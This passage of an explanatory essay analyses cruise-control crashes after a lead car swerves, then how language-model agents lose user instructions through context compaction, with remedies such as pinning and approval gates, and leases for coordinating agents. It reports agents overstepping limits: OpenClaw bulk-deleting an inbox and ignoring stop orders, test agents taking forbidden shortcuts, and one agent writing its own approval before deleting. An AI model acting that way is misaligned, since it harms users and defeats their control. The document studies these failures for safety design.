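Neither the driver nor the automatic emergency brakes slowed the car. The truck was empty and the driver reported no injuries.

If the acceleration was constant over the last three seconds, it was about 1.5 m/s² and the car covered about 35 metres, which was plenty of room to stop. From 21 mph (9.4 m/s), braking at a moderate 4 m/s² takes 11 metres, or 20 metres if the braking starts a second late. Instead the car sped up to 30.9 mph, and its kinetic energy at impact was (30.9 / 21)² ≈ 2.2 times its energy at 21 mph.

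Accelerating also left less time to brake. The table compares three things the car could have done over those 35 metres. The last column gives the latest moment at which braking at 4 m/s² would still have stopped the car short of the truck.

| After losing its leader, the car | Reaches the truck after | Impact speed if nobody brakes | Must start braking within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates as it did | 3.0 s | 31 mph | 1.6 s |
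| Accelerates at only 0.5 m/s² | 3.4 s | 25 mph | 2.1 s |
| Holds 21 mph | 3.7 s | 21 mph | 2.5 s |

Holding its speed would therefore have given the car, or its driver, almost a second longer to react. It is less clear whether the software could have used that second. The software detected the truck about 2.5 seconds after the acceleration began. If it needed 2.5 seconds of clear view, a car holding 21 mph would have detected the truck from 11 metres away, almost exactly the car's braking distance. But if the software could recognise the truck only from about 7 metres, a car braking at 4 m/s² from 21 mph would still have hit it at about 13 mph. Investigators had no data from the camera, so they couldn't settle this.

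The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, his use of it in ways Tesla had advised against, and a design that let him disengage from driving. It did not list the acceleration as a cause, which is defensible because a car that held 21 mph would also have hit the truck if nobody had braked. But the acceleration made the crash harder to avoid and more violent.

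### Mountain View, March 2018

Two months later, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane in Mountain View, California, and drove into the paved triangle between the motorway and an exit ramp. It hit the end of a concrete barrier, and the driver died.

According to the preliminary investigation's timeline, reproduced by Electrek (2018), the Tesla was following another vehicle at about 65 mph eight seconds before impact. One second later it began to steer left, still following that vehicle. Four seconds before impact it was no longer following a vehicle, and in the last three seconds it accelerated from 62 to 70.8 mph without braking or swerving. Its set speed was 75 mph (Fortune, 2018).

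In this case the Tesla was already steering left by mistake three seconds before it lost its leader, and it probably lost the leader because of that turn. The car had steered towards the same spot on earlier trips, according to ABC7 News, and the driver had had to take over to stay in his lane. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, lists the steering as a cause, along with the driver's distraction, probably by a phone game, and his overreliance on Autopilot.

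The acceleration made a smaller difference than in Culver City. The car covered about 89 metres in the last three seconds. At a steady 62 mph it would have reached the barrier only 0.2 seconds later, with about 23% less energy. Braking at 4 m/s² over the whole distance would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, or to about 37 mph if the braking had started one second later. Either reduction might have saved the driver's life, though the barrier's crash cushion was already damaged and no longer worked.

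If a car loses its leader while turning, that is some evidence that the car itself has left the lane. If it has, its set speed is no longer a suitable goal, because the driver chose that speed for driving on a road.

### Two fatal crashes at a steady speed

The most recent official investigation of this kind, the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), covers two crashes in early 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise. BlueCruise steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways. In San Antonio, a Ford doing 74.7 mph hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford doing 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone hit a car that had stopped behind a broken-down one, and the drivers of the two stopped cars died.

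In both cases, a vehicle further ahead had swerved around the obstacle moments before. But the NTSB concluded that the San Antonio crash was not a cut-out. The driver who swerved said the crash came 5 to 15 seconds after she changed lanes, and the Ford had probably not been directly behind her. The Ford had about 12 seconds of clear road to detect the Honda.

The evidence from the Philadelphia crash is less certain. Two seconds before impact, the Ford's sensors were still tracking a moving vehicle, almost certainly the one that had swerved, which by then was in the next lane. They detected the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact. The module storing this data kept only the last two seconds before the crash, so investigators couldn't tell when the other vehicle had changed lanes or whether it had been hiding the stopped car.

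Both Fords held an almost constant speed, so their crashes are evidence about the default goal itself, not evidence against resuming speed after a loss. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles, which Ford defines as those its sensors have never detected moving. Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for no reason, because at long range the sensors may mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car.

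This makes a leader more valuable than the speed rule alone suggests. If the leader stops behind a broken-down car, the Ford should slow down too, because it has already registered the leader as moving. If the leader swerves around the car instead, the cruise control isn't designed to brake for the stopped car. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that should still work at that speed, but it brakes only at the highest of six confidence levels, and the level recorded in Philadelphia was the lowest.

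### Why a swerve is evidence of an obstacle

Drivers who change lanes to avoid something tend to do it differently from drivers who change lanes for other reasons. In Culver City, the leader averaged only about 12 mph over the three seconds before it changed lanes, while the Tesla behind it did 21 mph.

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the inference. Suppose that one departure in 10,000 reveals a stopped vehicle, and that the departing driver slows down and then swerves in half of those cases but in only 1% of the others. Out of a million departures, 100 reveal a stopped vehicle, and the driver slows and then swerves in 50 of them. The driver also does so in about 10,000 harmless departures. A car whose leader slows and then swerves therefore has about a 1 in 200 chance of facing a stopped vehicle, 50 times the chance across all departures.

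A calm departure only halves the risk, to about 1 in 20,000, because half the drivers avoiding an obstacle also move over calmly. The driver who avoided the Honda in San Antonio told investigators she changed lanes faster than usual but did not jerk the car.

On these numbers, 199 of every 200 swerves are still harmless, so a car that braked hard after each one would be a nuisance and might get hit from behind. Instead, it could hold its speed after every departure and slow gently after a suspicious one. In the earlier example, holding speed for three seconds delayed the driver by one second.

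Where the leader swerves also matters. Four seconds before the Culver City impact, the leader was 33 metres ahead of the Tesla and about 11 metres short of the truck. The Tesla had good evidence that the road was clear as far as the leader, but none about the road beyond. A car could treat the place where its leader left the lane as the end of the known road until its sensors had checked further. At 21 mph, the Tesla could have stopped within 33 metres, even with a one-second delay.

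This rule is harder to apply at speed. A car travelling at 30 m/s with a time gap of 1.1 seconds is 33 metres behind its leader and needs about 112 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². It would need a far larger gap to stop where its leader left the lane, and few drivers would accept such a gap.

### The makers' reply

Tesla says the driver is responsible. The owner's manual specifically warned that cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph when the vehicle ahead moved out of the way. It also called the feature a convenience, "not a collision warning or avoidance system". After the Culver City findings, the company told Fortune (2019) that its data showed drivers were safer with Autopilot than without assistance.

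Ford's manual likewise makes drivers responsible for watching the road at all times. Company representatives told the NTSB that they wouldn't expect the current generation of combined radar and camera systems to be confident enough to brake for a stationary car when traveling at high speed at night.

The reply is somewhat persuasive because all four drivers had agreed to supervise, and investigators found that all four were inattentive. An attentive driver can also use the leader's swerve as a warning, which the cruise control on these cars apparently did not do.

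But the driver has to react quickly. In the simulator study described in the previous section, the median driver needed 4.6 seconds to take over from a self-driving car. In Culver City, only 3 to 4 seconds passed between the cut-out and the impact. The NTSB cites another simulator study, by Horrey and Wickens, in which people driving manually looked back at the road to find a hazard about 2.5 seconds away. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed, while those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and crashed more often. In Culver City, moderate braking after a 2-second response would not have prevented the crash because the car was accelerating, but it would have if the car had held its speed.

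The cars were also poor at detecting inattention, so a car that relied on the driver as its fallback could lose that fallback without any warning. BlueCruise restarted its five-second distraction timer after a glance at the road of 0.2 seconds, which was the length of the San Antonio driver's last glance. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably holding a phone in her line of sight to the road, and the system rated her as attentive with high confidence.

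Tesla's safety comparison doesn't answer the question either, because it averages over whole journeys and gives no rate for the seconds after a leader leaves. In a closer comparison, summarised by the NTSB, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. It found no reduction in crash rates from the automation.

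### Ways to resume speed more carefully

The simplest change is to delay or limit the acceleration. Neither needs new sensors, and the Culver City table suggests that both would gain useful time. Traffic would be slower, though, since returning to the set speed sooner worked better in Shang and Wang's simulations, described earlier. A delay of two or three seconds might keep most of the benefit of returning sooner, but this would need testing.

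A second change would make the acceleration depend on the driver. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), from the European car-safety testing programme, already rewards this after a stop in traffic. In one run, a tester waits five seconds, puts a pedestrian dummy between the stopped car and its leader, and has the leader drive off. The car must stay still until the dummy has gone. In a second run, the person in the driver's seat looks away as the leader leaves, and the car must stay still until that person has looked at the road for at least half a second. Cars could apply the same two checks before speeding up in a newly empty lane, although the Philadelphia crash shows that the check on the driver can fail.

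Cars can also get information about the road beyond the leader. Euro NCAP gives up to three points to cars that exchange hazard reports over the mobile network or by direct radio. The reports cover hazards such as stopped vehicles, recent crashes and emergency vehicles with flashing lights. A report of the fire truck could have reached the Tesla while the leader was still blocking its view. This works only if some vehicle has already sent a report, so it can't protect the first car to arrive.

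### Cut-out tests

In Euro NCAP's current cut-out test, a car with its cruise control set to 70 km/h follows a leader doing 50. In a second run, the cruise control is set to 90 km/h and the leader does 70. The leader starts to change lanes, without signalling, three seconds before it would hit a stationary dummy car. (The NTSB, citing an October 2025 version, describes that car as moving.) Because the set speed is 20 km/h above the leader's in both runs, the test should expose a car that speeds up as soon as the lane looks empty.

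A run earns full marks if the cruise control avoids the collision without braking harder than about 5 m/s². It earns half marks if the cruise control cuts the impact speed by more than 15 km/h before the emergency brakes act. Stopping from 50 km/h at 5 m/s² takes 19 metres, and the leader starts to move out of the lane 42 metres from the dummy, so a car that reacts promptly can earn full marks.

The test has little effect on a car's overall result. Cutting out in front of a stationary car is worth one of the 40 points for vehicle assistance, and a version with a motorcycle is worth half a point. The test's top speed of 90 km/h (56 mph) is also well below the speed of either Ford. The published grades don't isolate the test. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) announced overall ratings, including "Very Good" for four cars and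 "Moderate" for the Tesla Model S and Volvo EX30.

The best public results come from a July 2025 test in China, in which the car platform Dongchedi, working with the state broadcaster CCTV, tested 36 cars on a closed motorway (TechNode, 2025). In the first scenario, the leader suddenly changed lanes and revealed a stopped car, with traffic on the left. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) reports that most cars did badly or only moderately well in every scenario. Several swerved before braking and left themselves too little time to slow down. A Xiaomi SU7 braked, briefly released the brakes, braked again and crashed. The test driver often said that the cars had been following too closely.

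The two Teslas each failed only one scenario, and neither failed the cut-out, so cars on sale in 2025 could pass it at least once. But Dongchedi gave each car only one attempt per scenario, and a car that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single attempt. Critics also questioned how well Dongchedi had controlled the conditions, according to Bridging News.

From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to brake automatically in an emergency at up to 90 mph. According to the NTSB, the rule's tests use a lead vehicle that is stopped, slower or braking. None starts with the stopped vehicle hidden behind another. The rule should make a mistaken return to the set speed less harmful, but manufacturers could meet it without changing when their cars accelerate.

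### How often does resuming speed do harm?

Nobody can answer this from crash reports alone, as Ford's records show. The module from the Philadelphia crash kept two seconds of data from before the crash, and the one from San Antonio kept nothing, possibly because it lost power. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators. For each crash, an analyst would need to know when the car lost its leader, its set speed, how hard it then accelerated and when it first detected the obstacle. Ten or fifteen seconds of data from before each crash would usually be enough.

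The analyst would also need to know how often leaders leave without incident. Without that number, four crashes could mean that resuming speed is reckless or that it is extremely safe. Manufacturers could collect it, since many cars already send them driving data. It would give q, the share of losses after which the default goal is dangerous.

The acceptable value of q is very low when the alternative is a short delay. If a three-second hold delays the trip by one second, and a death takes away 40 years of life, or about 1.3 billion seconds, the hold is worthwhile if it prevents at least one death per 1.3 billion departures. To show with 95% confidence that immediate acceleration causes deaths less often than that, a manufacturer would need to record about 3.8 billion departures without a death.

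Counting near misses would answer the question sooner. A manufacturer could update half its cars, chosen at random, to hold their speed for three seconds after losing a leader. It could then compare how often the cars in each half had to brake hard in the next ten seconds, and how often another car hit them from behind.

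## Can a language-model agent tell that it has lost an instruction?

Every fallback needs a trigger, such as a timer that runs out when a drone loses contact with its pilot. A language-model agent may have no trigger after its context is compacted. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), which proposes a mathematical framework for compaction, notes that the model no longer receives the discarded information in later steps of the session.

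This suggests that the agent can't notice the loss, and that any protection has to come from the software around it. The opposite view is that a summary usually keeps some trace of what it leaves out. If the summary lists 200 emails the agent suggested deleting and none it deleted, a careful model could guess that the user wanted to decide what to delete.

The dispute is about such traces. Suppose a user's order to wait is lost, and the summary is word for word what it would have been if the user had never given it. The model receives the same input in both cases, so it behaves the same way, apart from random variation, and can't notice the loss. The most it can do is be cautious with every user, including those who gave no such order.

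### What happened to Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue works on safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She tried the OpenClaw agent on a test inbox for weeks before giving it her real one (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*).

On 23 February 2026 Yue posted a screenshot of what followed. As Willison describes it, the agent was running terminal commands to delete emails in bulk. It labelled one command a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She had to run to the computer and kill the agent's processes.

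The screenshot shows the deletion commands and the failed attempts to stop them. The explanation that compaction had removed the order to wait comes from Yue, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records it as her report. The compaction summary would show whether the order was missing, but the press accounts don't reproduce it.

Yue's explanation fits the facts well. The same request had worked on an inbox too small to trigger compaction. The agent still had its list of emails to keep, so it had lost the order while keeping the task. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that she had given the order only in the chat and not in OpenClaw's memory file, whose contents survive compaction.

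The agent might have deleted emails even if it still had the order to wait. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one and wrote, "that's the part I haven't figured out yet". A leftover instruction like that could have encouraged the agent to delete emails.

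Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new orders to stop. The program may not have passed them to the model until the current task was finished. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the word "stop" on its own, which none of her messages matched exactly.

Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her telling it not to act without approval. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes its answer: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The answer is weak evidence that the agent had the order all along, because her question restated it and the agent may just have agreed with her.

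### Repeating the incident in an experiment

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause such deletions. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told. The emails totaled about 157,000 tokens, and the software compacted the conversation when it passed 100,000 tokens. After that, the scripted user only said things like "Continue." The agent could delete emails without a further check.

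| Condition | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the order restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the order in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). In the 75 sessions where the summary left the order out, it deleted emails in 28 (37%). These percentages are less precise than they look, because the 100 sessions came from only 20 compacted conversations, each continued in five ways. Still, they show that Yue's explanation is realistic.

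In the other 47 sessions without the order, the agent deleted nothing. It may not have noticed that the order was missing, because the summary may still have described the task as suggesting deletions. In a session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the summary instead described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

The 13 deletions after a reminder show that a model can have an instruction and still break it. In one session, the agent itself wrote a statement resembling approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation in the same step as a deletion, and eventually deleted eight emails.

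In a wider set of tests, Wang and colleagues placed 15 different constraints in long conversations, then compacted the conversations with several models and methods. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the constraints. At 100,000 tokens, a typical summary was about 180 times shorter than the conversation, so there was little room for anything but the task. Summaries of short conversations kept many more of the constraints, about 90% in one setting with 10,000 tokens.

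Keeping the full conversation didn't reliably ensure compliance either, because an instruction can lose much of its influence while it is still in the context window. When the constraint was near the start of an uncompacted conversation, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant answer in 59–71% of two-option tests, compared with 46–51% when it had never received the constraint. When the conversation was compacted and the constraint added at the end, it complied in 94–98%.

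### Company rules and trained norms

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran a similar test on seven models from different developers. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some unrelated work, the user asked for something that would break the rule. No model complied when it had the full conversation. After one compaction, models complied in 30% of sessions, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

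For five of the models, a separate language model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. There were no violations in the 90 sessions where it found the rule, compared with a violation rate of 38% in the 315 sessions where it didn't. These figures include sessions in which someone had tried to make the summariser drop the rule.

The type of rule made a large difference. The table gives the rise in violations after compaction, averaged over the seven models.

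| Rule | Rise in violations (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Don't email people outside the company | 62 |
| Send status reports only through the set channel | 43 |
| Don't spend more than $100 | 43 |
| Make changes only in the approved data-centre region | 33 |
| Don't destroy production data | 14 |
| Don't read secret login keys | 10 |
| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | 0 |
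| Don't switch off security logging | 0 |

The average rise was 50 points for the first five rules, which are one organization's arbitrary choices, and 6 points for the last four, which models often follow anyway because of their training. Compaction can remove either kind of rule from the context, but it doesn't change the model's weights. A model that has lost the written ban on disclosing social security numbers still refuses to disclose one, but it has no comparable reason to refuse to email an outside lawyer.

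When its instructions disappear, a model thus falls back on a default from its training. It carries out ordinary requests and refuses those its developers taught it to regard as harmful. This default protects fairly well against dangers that are the same for everyone, but it can't include what one user has forbidden. Tidying an inbox is an ordinary request, so the default didn't cover Yue's order to wait, just as it didn't cover the company rules.

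Developers could train models to ask before any bulk deletion, and that habit would survive compaction. But the models would then also ask the many users who want their junk mail deleted without questions.

### The summariser matters more than the acting model

An agent usually writes its own summary, so a test of the whole agent can't show whether the fault lies in the summary or in the later decision. Chen separated the two by having each of three models continue from its own summaries and from those of the other two. The table shows how often the acting model broke a company rule in 15 sessions for each of the nine combinations of summary writer and acting model.

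| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% | 60% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% | 53% |

When GLM worked from another model's summary, it broke the rule in about half of the sessions. It had seemed immune to the problem because its own summaries usually included the rule.

Violations depend on both the summariser and the acting model, but more on the summariser. Averaged over the table, changing the summariser moves the violation rate by up to 51 points, compared with up to 26 for changing the acting model. Chen's conclusion that violations depend only on the summariser is therefore a little too strong.

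The summariser's instructions matter too. When Chen cut the permitted summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Where a rule is stored makes an even clearer difference. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, but didn't rise when it was in the system message, a block of text from the operator that the software doesn't compact.

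Long-running agents compact their context many times, and each summary builds on the last. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) measured how many safety rules from real coding-agent configuration files survive this process. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the compaction prompt from Anthropic's Claude Code, 53% of the rules survived one round and 10% survived five. If each round kept a random 53% of the remaining rules, only 4% would be left after five, so some rules are evidently easier to keep than others.

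### Good scores, missing rules

Ordinary performance tests often don't reveal such losses. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch, and varied how early compaction began. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, although GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run when compaction began earliest and twice when it began latest. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did worse on one of the three benchmarks when it compacted early.

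The program-rebuilding task came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original program. The summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but on average about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and two from the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7.

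Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the information is stored. An agent that forgets its progress can reread the files it has written, but the rules were only in the conversation. Their study of 44 real coding sessions supports this explanation, since the summaries lost 6% of users' requirements about what to build, 36% of instructions about how to work, and 37% of limits on what to change.

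Overall, 81% of users' constraints survived in these sessions, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that real constraints usually concern the work in progress, while Wang and colleagues inserted most of theirs into unrelated conversations.

It is much less clear whether the missing rules led to violations. Salle and colleagues compared how agents behaved after a summary dropped a rule with how they behaved after a summary kept it.

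| Setting | Violations after the summary dropped the rule | Violations after it kept the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding programs | 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) | 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3%) |
| Real coding sessions | 7 of 24 cases (29%) | 26 of 137 cases (19%) |

Agents broke dropped rules more often in both settings, but chance alone would produce differences this large about three times in ten, so Salle and colleagues don't claim that losing a rule causes violations. A study would need about 8,000 cases of each kind to reliably distinguish a violation rate of 0.6% from one of 0.3%. Compaction can't be the main cause of Claude Opus 4.6's violations, because in 10 of its 12 rule-breaking runs it broke a rule before the first compaction.

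These results are compatible with Chen's much higher rates. Let d be the chance that a summary drops a rule, s the chance that the agent then meets a situation where the rule matters, and v the chance that it acts against the rule there. The chance of a violation caused by the loss is

d × s × v.

Chen ended every session with a request that tested the rule, so s was 1. In ordinary work, s is far smaller. For instance, if d is 50%, v is 40% and the rule matters after one compaction in 50, the agent breaks a lost rule after 0.4% of compactions. A performance test could miss failures that rare, but they would still matter to a user with a valuable inbox.

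### Do agents notice the gap?

Agents that noticed they had lost a rule would presumably be more careful than agents that never had one. Chen's results show little sign of this. When nobody had stated the rules, the seven models broke them in 47% of sessions. When a keyword check found that the rule had vanished from the summary, they broke it in 43%. The comparison is rough, because rules vanish more often with some models and tasks than with others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rules more often after compaction (59%) than when it had never been given any (37%). Chen suggests that the summary made the forbidden task look like normal pending work.

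These agents also had little opportunity to stop and ask, because their instructions told them to finish with a single action. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, gave agents more choice in simulated tasks that included restoring a web service and processing a refund. The agent could always finish by an approved route, report that it was blocked or ask the operator. Partway through, the software replaced the history with a summary that left out the limits, and then a forbidden shortcut became available.

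Five models took the shortcut in 62% of 250 runs without the limits in view, across ten kinds of task, but never when the limits were in view. In one task, the agent was supposed to prepare to restore an older version of some software and wait for a manager's approval. Without that instruction, it went ahead without approval in all 25 runs. In another task, the shortcut was to give someone privileged access to a system. The models took it in only 20% of runs, perhaps because they learn in training to be careful with access rights.

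Ying and colleagues also compared summaries directly, on four tasks where failures had been common.

| Summary | Unauthorized action | Safe ending |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the limits | 0% | 100% |
| Left out the limits | 87% | 13% |

The 13% that ended safely include both agents that asked the operator and agents that finished by the approved route. The results don't count these separately, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents noticed that they had lost an instruction.

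Models are somewhat better at noticing a lost instruction when the gap is obvious. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, some models asked for the missing task after "xxxx" had replaced it, though not reliably. An ordinary summary that drops an instruction leaves no such visible gap.

### Restoring the instruction or supplying a fallback

Pinning prevents the loss: the software keeps the rules in a protected store and puts them back word for word after every compaction, so the agent can always refer to them. In Chen's tests, this cut violations to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. The agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, so pinning didn't make them overly cautious.

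To decide what to pin, Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message and record any lasting constraint in a separate register, which the software then added to the summary. The register kept 90–95% of constraints, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Just telling the summariser to preserve constraints worked far less well, keeping at most 38% in the hardest conversations. The register did worst on limits on actions, such as Yue's, missing about one in eight.

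A register must also remove an order once the user lifts it, or the agent will keep waiting after being told to go ahead. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such controls, reports that memory stores which only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had changed. Registers are also vulnerable to forged instructions, which a later section covers.

The same review cites a programming test in which replacing older tool results with placeholders cost less than having a model summarise them, and agents solved about as many problems. It infers that rewriting the context, rather than shortening it, causes the loss of constraints. Chen's results count against this. Cutting off the oldest messages rewrites nothing, yet it produced the most violations of the four methods tested (38%), while a method that kept the oldest message produced none. The important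 factor is whether the user's own words stay in the context. Replacing the emails with placeholders would probably have worked in Yue's case, because the emails filled the context window and the order was a single sentence.

Checking a list of instructions after each compaction can restore any that were lost and trigger a fallback. Zerhoudi and colleagues first identify the safety rules and keep them unchanged. A program then looks for each rule in the compacted text and restores any that are missing. If they don't all fit, it marks the result as unsafe, and other software can then stop the agent or ask the user. Like a missed heartbeat, the mark lets the system detect a loss that would otherwise go unnoticed.

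The check misses any rule that was never added to the list. A standard language-model classifier recognised only 62% of rules phrased as plain facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Asking instead whether some action would become unsafe without the sentence raised this to 90%. Half the sentences in a sample of official medicine warnings were phrased as facts.

An approval gate outside the model works even when every copy of the instruction is lost. The software blocks certain actions until the user confirms them, so the agent has to stop and ask even if it hasn't noticed the loss. A gate on the delete function would have prevented every deletion in the inbox experiment, including those in the 13 sessions where the agent had just received a reminder. The gate must accept approval only from the user, because one of those agents wrote its own approval.

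A gate fails when the agent can take the same action another way. Yue's agent deleted emails through terminal commands, so a gate on one delete button might not have stopped it. Read-only access to the mail account would have been safer. Instructions about the quality of the work, such as "prefer primary sources", are also hard to enforce with a gate. And a gate doesn't restore a lost instruction, so an agent that has lost an order to wait may keep proposing deletions that its user has to refuse.

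| Remedy | Restores the reference | Supplies a fallback | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning or a separate register | Yes | No | Misses some rules, and the model may break a rule it has |
| Checking a list after compaction | Yes, if the rules fit | Provides the trigger | Can't detect a rule that isn't on the list |
| Approval gate outside the model | No | Yes | Covers only the actions it controls |
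| Saved copy of the conversation | Only if the agent rereads it | No | An agent that hasn't noticed the loss has no reason to look |

A sensible design for an email agent pins the user's instructions and gates deletion. Pinning lets the agent do the job as the user wanted, and the gate limits the damage when pinning fails.

### An experiment on noticing

A better test would separate noticing from general caution. Researchers could give agents the inbox task with four kinds of summary:

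1. The summary keeps the order to wait.
2. The order is missing, but traces remain, such as a long list of suggested deletions with none carried out.
3. The user never gave such an order, and there are no traces of one.
4. The user gave the order and later lifted it, and the summary records only that the agent may now delete.

The agent could delete emails, ask the user, or open the saved conversation. If it asks or opens the conversation more often with the second summary than with the third, it is responding to the traces. If it does so just as often with the fourth, it is raising false alarms.

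If agents paused in 10% of sessions without traces and 20% of sessions with them, the researchers would need about 200 separately compacted conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Continuing the same 20 conversations many times wouldn't be enough.

They could also make the traces more and more obvious, ending with a line inserted by the software: "This summary may omit instructions from the user. The full conversation is saved in this file." If agents reliably checked the saved conversation when they received that line but missed subtler traces, developers could easily add it to every summary.

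## Who is in charge when a handoff between agents fails?

Many systems now divide a job among several language-model agents. One agent, the coordinator, reads the user's request, writes a brief for each of the others (the workers) and combines their results. The workers may never receive the user's own words, so they rely on the coordinator to tell them what the user wants. If it crashes or leaves something out of a brief, the workers have no earlier conversation to check for the missing information.

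The workers could finish their tasks anyway, because the user asked for the work and a half-finished job may be worse than none. They could stop, on the grounds that their permission came through the coordinator and ended with it. Or they could choose a new coordinator to keep the job going under one agent's direction. Engineers who build systems of cooperating computers have dealt with this choice for decades. Their methods settle who may act, but help less in working out what the user wanted.

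### Authority that expires

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over something for a limited time. Gray and Cheriton designed it for workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. A workstation with a ten-second lease on a file can use its copy for ten seconds without checking whether the file has changed. If someone wants to change the file during that time, the server requests approval from each leaseholder. If one doesn't respond, the server waits for that lease to run out and then makes the change. A crashed workstation therefore delays the others by ten seconds at most, and nobody has to establish whether it crashed.

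Shorter leases reduce the wait but need more renewals. If a workstation reads a file R times a second and the lease lasts t seconds, renewals take this fraction of the messages it would send if it checked before every read:

1 / (1 + R × t).

Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second. At that rate, a 10-second lease cuts the messages to about 10%. A 30-second lease would cut them only a little further, to about 4%, and would triple the wait.

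Leases depend on clocks, so a holder whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. The holder should stop early to allow for clock error and the time the lease took to arrive. If each could be half a second, the holder can safely use a ten-second lease for only nine seconds.

A coordinator could grant its workers leases in the same way and renew them every minute. If the coordinator disappeared, the workers' permission to act would run out without anyone telling them to stop. The shutdown timer in OpenAI's Model Spec, described earlier, works on the same principle.

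### Electing a new leader

A lease ends a silent coordinator's authority but doesn't determine who takes over. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a method that a group of servers (typically five) uses to choose a new coordinator and keep identical records.

1. The leader sends regular heartbeats. Each server has its own random timeout, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds.
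2. The first server to reach its timeout starts an election. It raises the term number, which counts periods of leadership, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
3. Each server votes for at most one candidate per term. A candidate with votes from a majority of the whole group becomes leader.
4. If nobody wins, the servers wait for new random times and hold another election.

Two candidates can't win the same term, because each server has only one vote per term and any two majorities of the five servers share at least one server. If a network fault separates three servers from the other two, the three can elect a leader and continue, but the two can't complete any new commands.

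The new leader also needs a record of what the old one did. Each server keeps a log of commands, and a command is generally final once the leader has copied it to a majority of servers. Servers don't vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than their own, so the winner has every final command. Commands that the old leader had received but that were not yet final may be lost.

### Two agents that both act as leader

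A timeout doesn't prove that a leader has failed. In an essay on locks shared between computers, Kleppmann (2016) notes that programs sometimes freeze for minutes, and that a network fault at GitHub once delayed messages by about 90 seconds. A leader that freezes and then resumes may not detect that another has replaced it.

Suppose agents A and B can each coordinate orders for a shop that has ten units of a product. Only the agent holding the lease, which lasts ten seconds, may change the stock figure. Each new lease comes with a higher number, called a fencing token, and the agent sends this token with every change.

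| Time | Event | Stock figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A gets a lease with token 33 and reads the figure | 10 |
| 2 s | A sells two units, confirms that its lease is valid, and freezes | 10 |
| 10 s | A's lease expires | 10 |
| 11 s | B gets a lease with token 34 and reads the figure | 10 |
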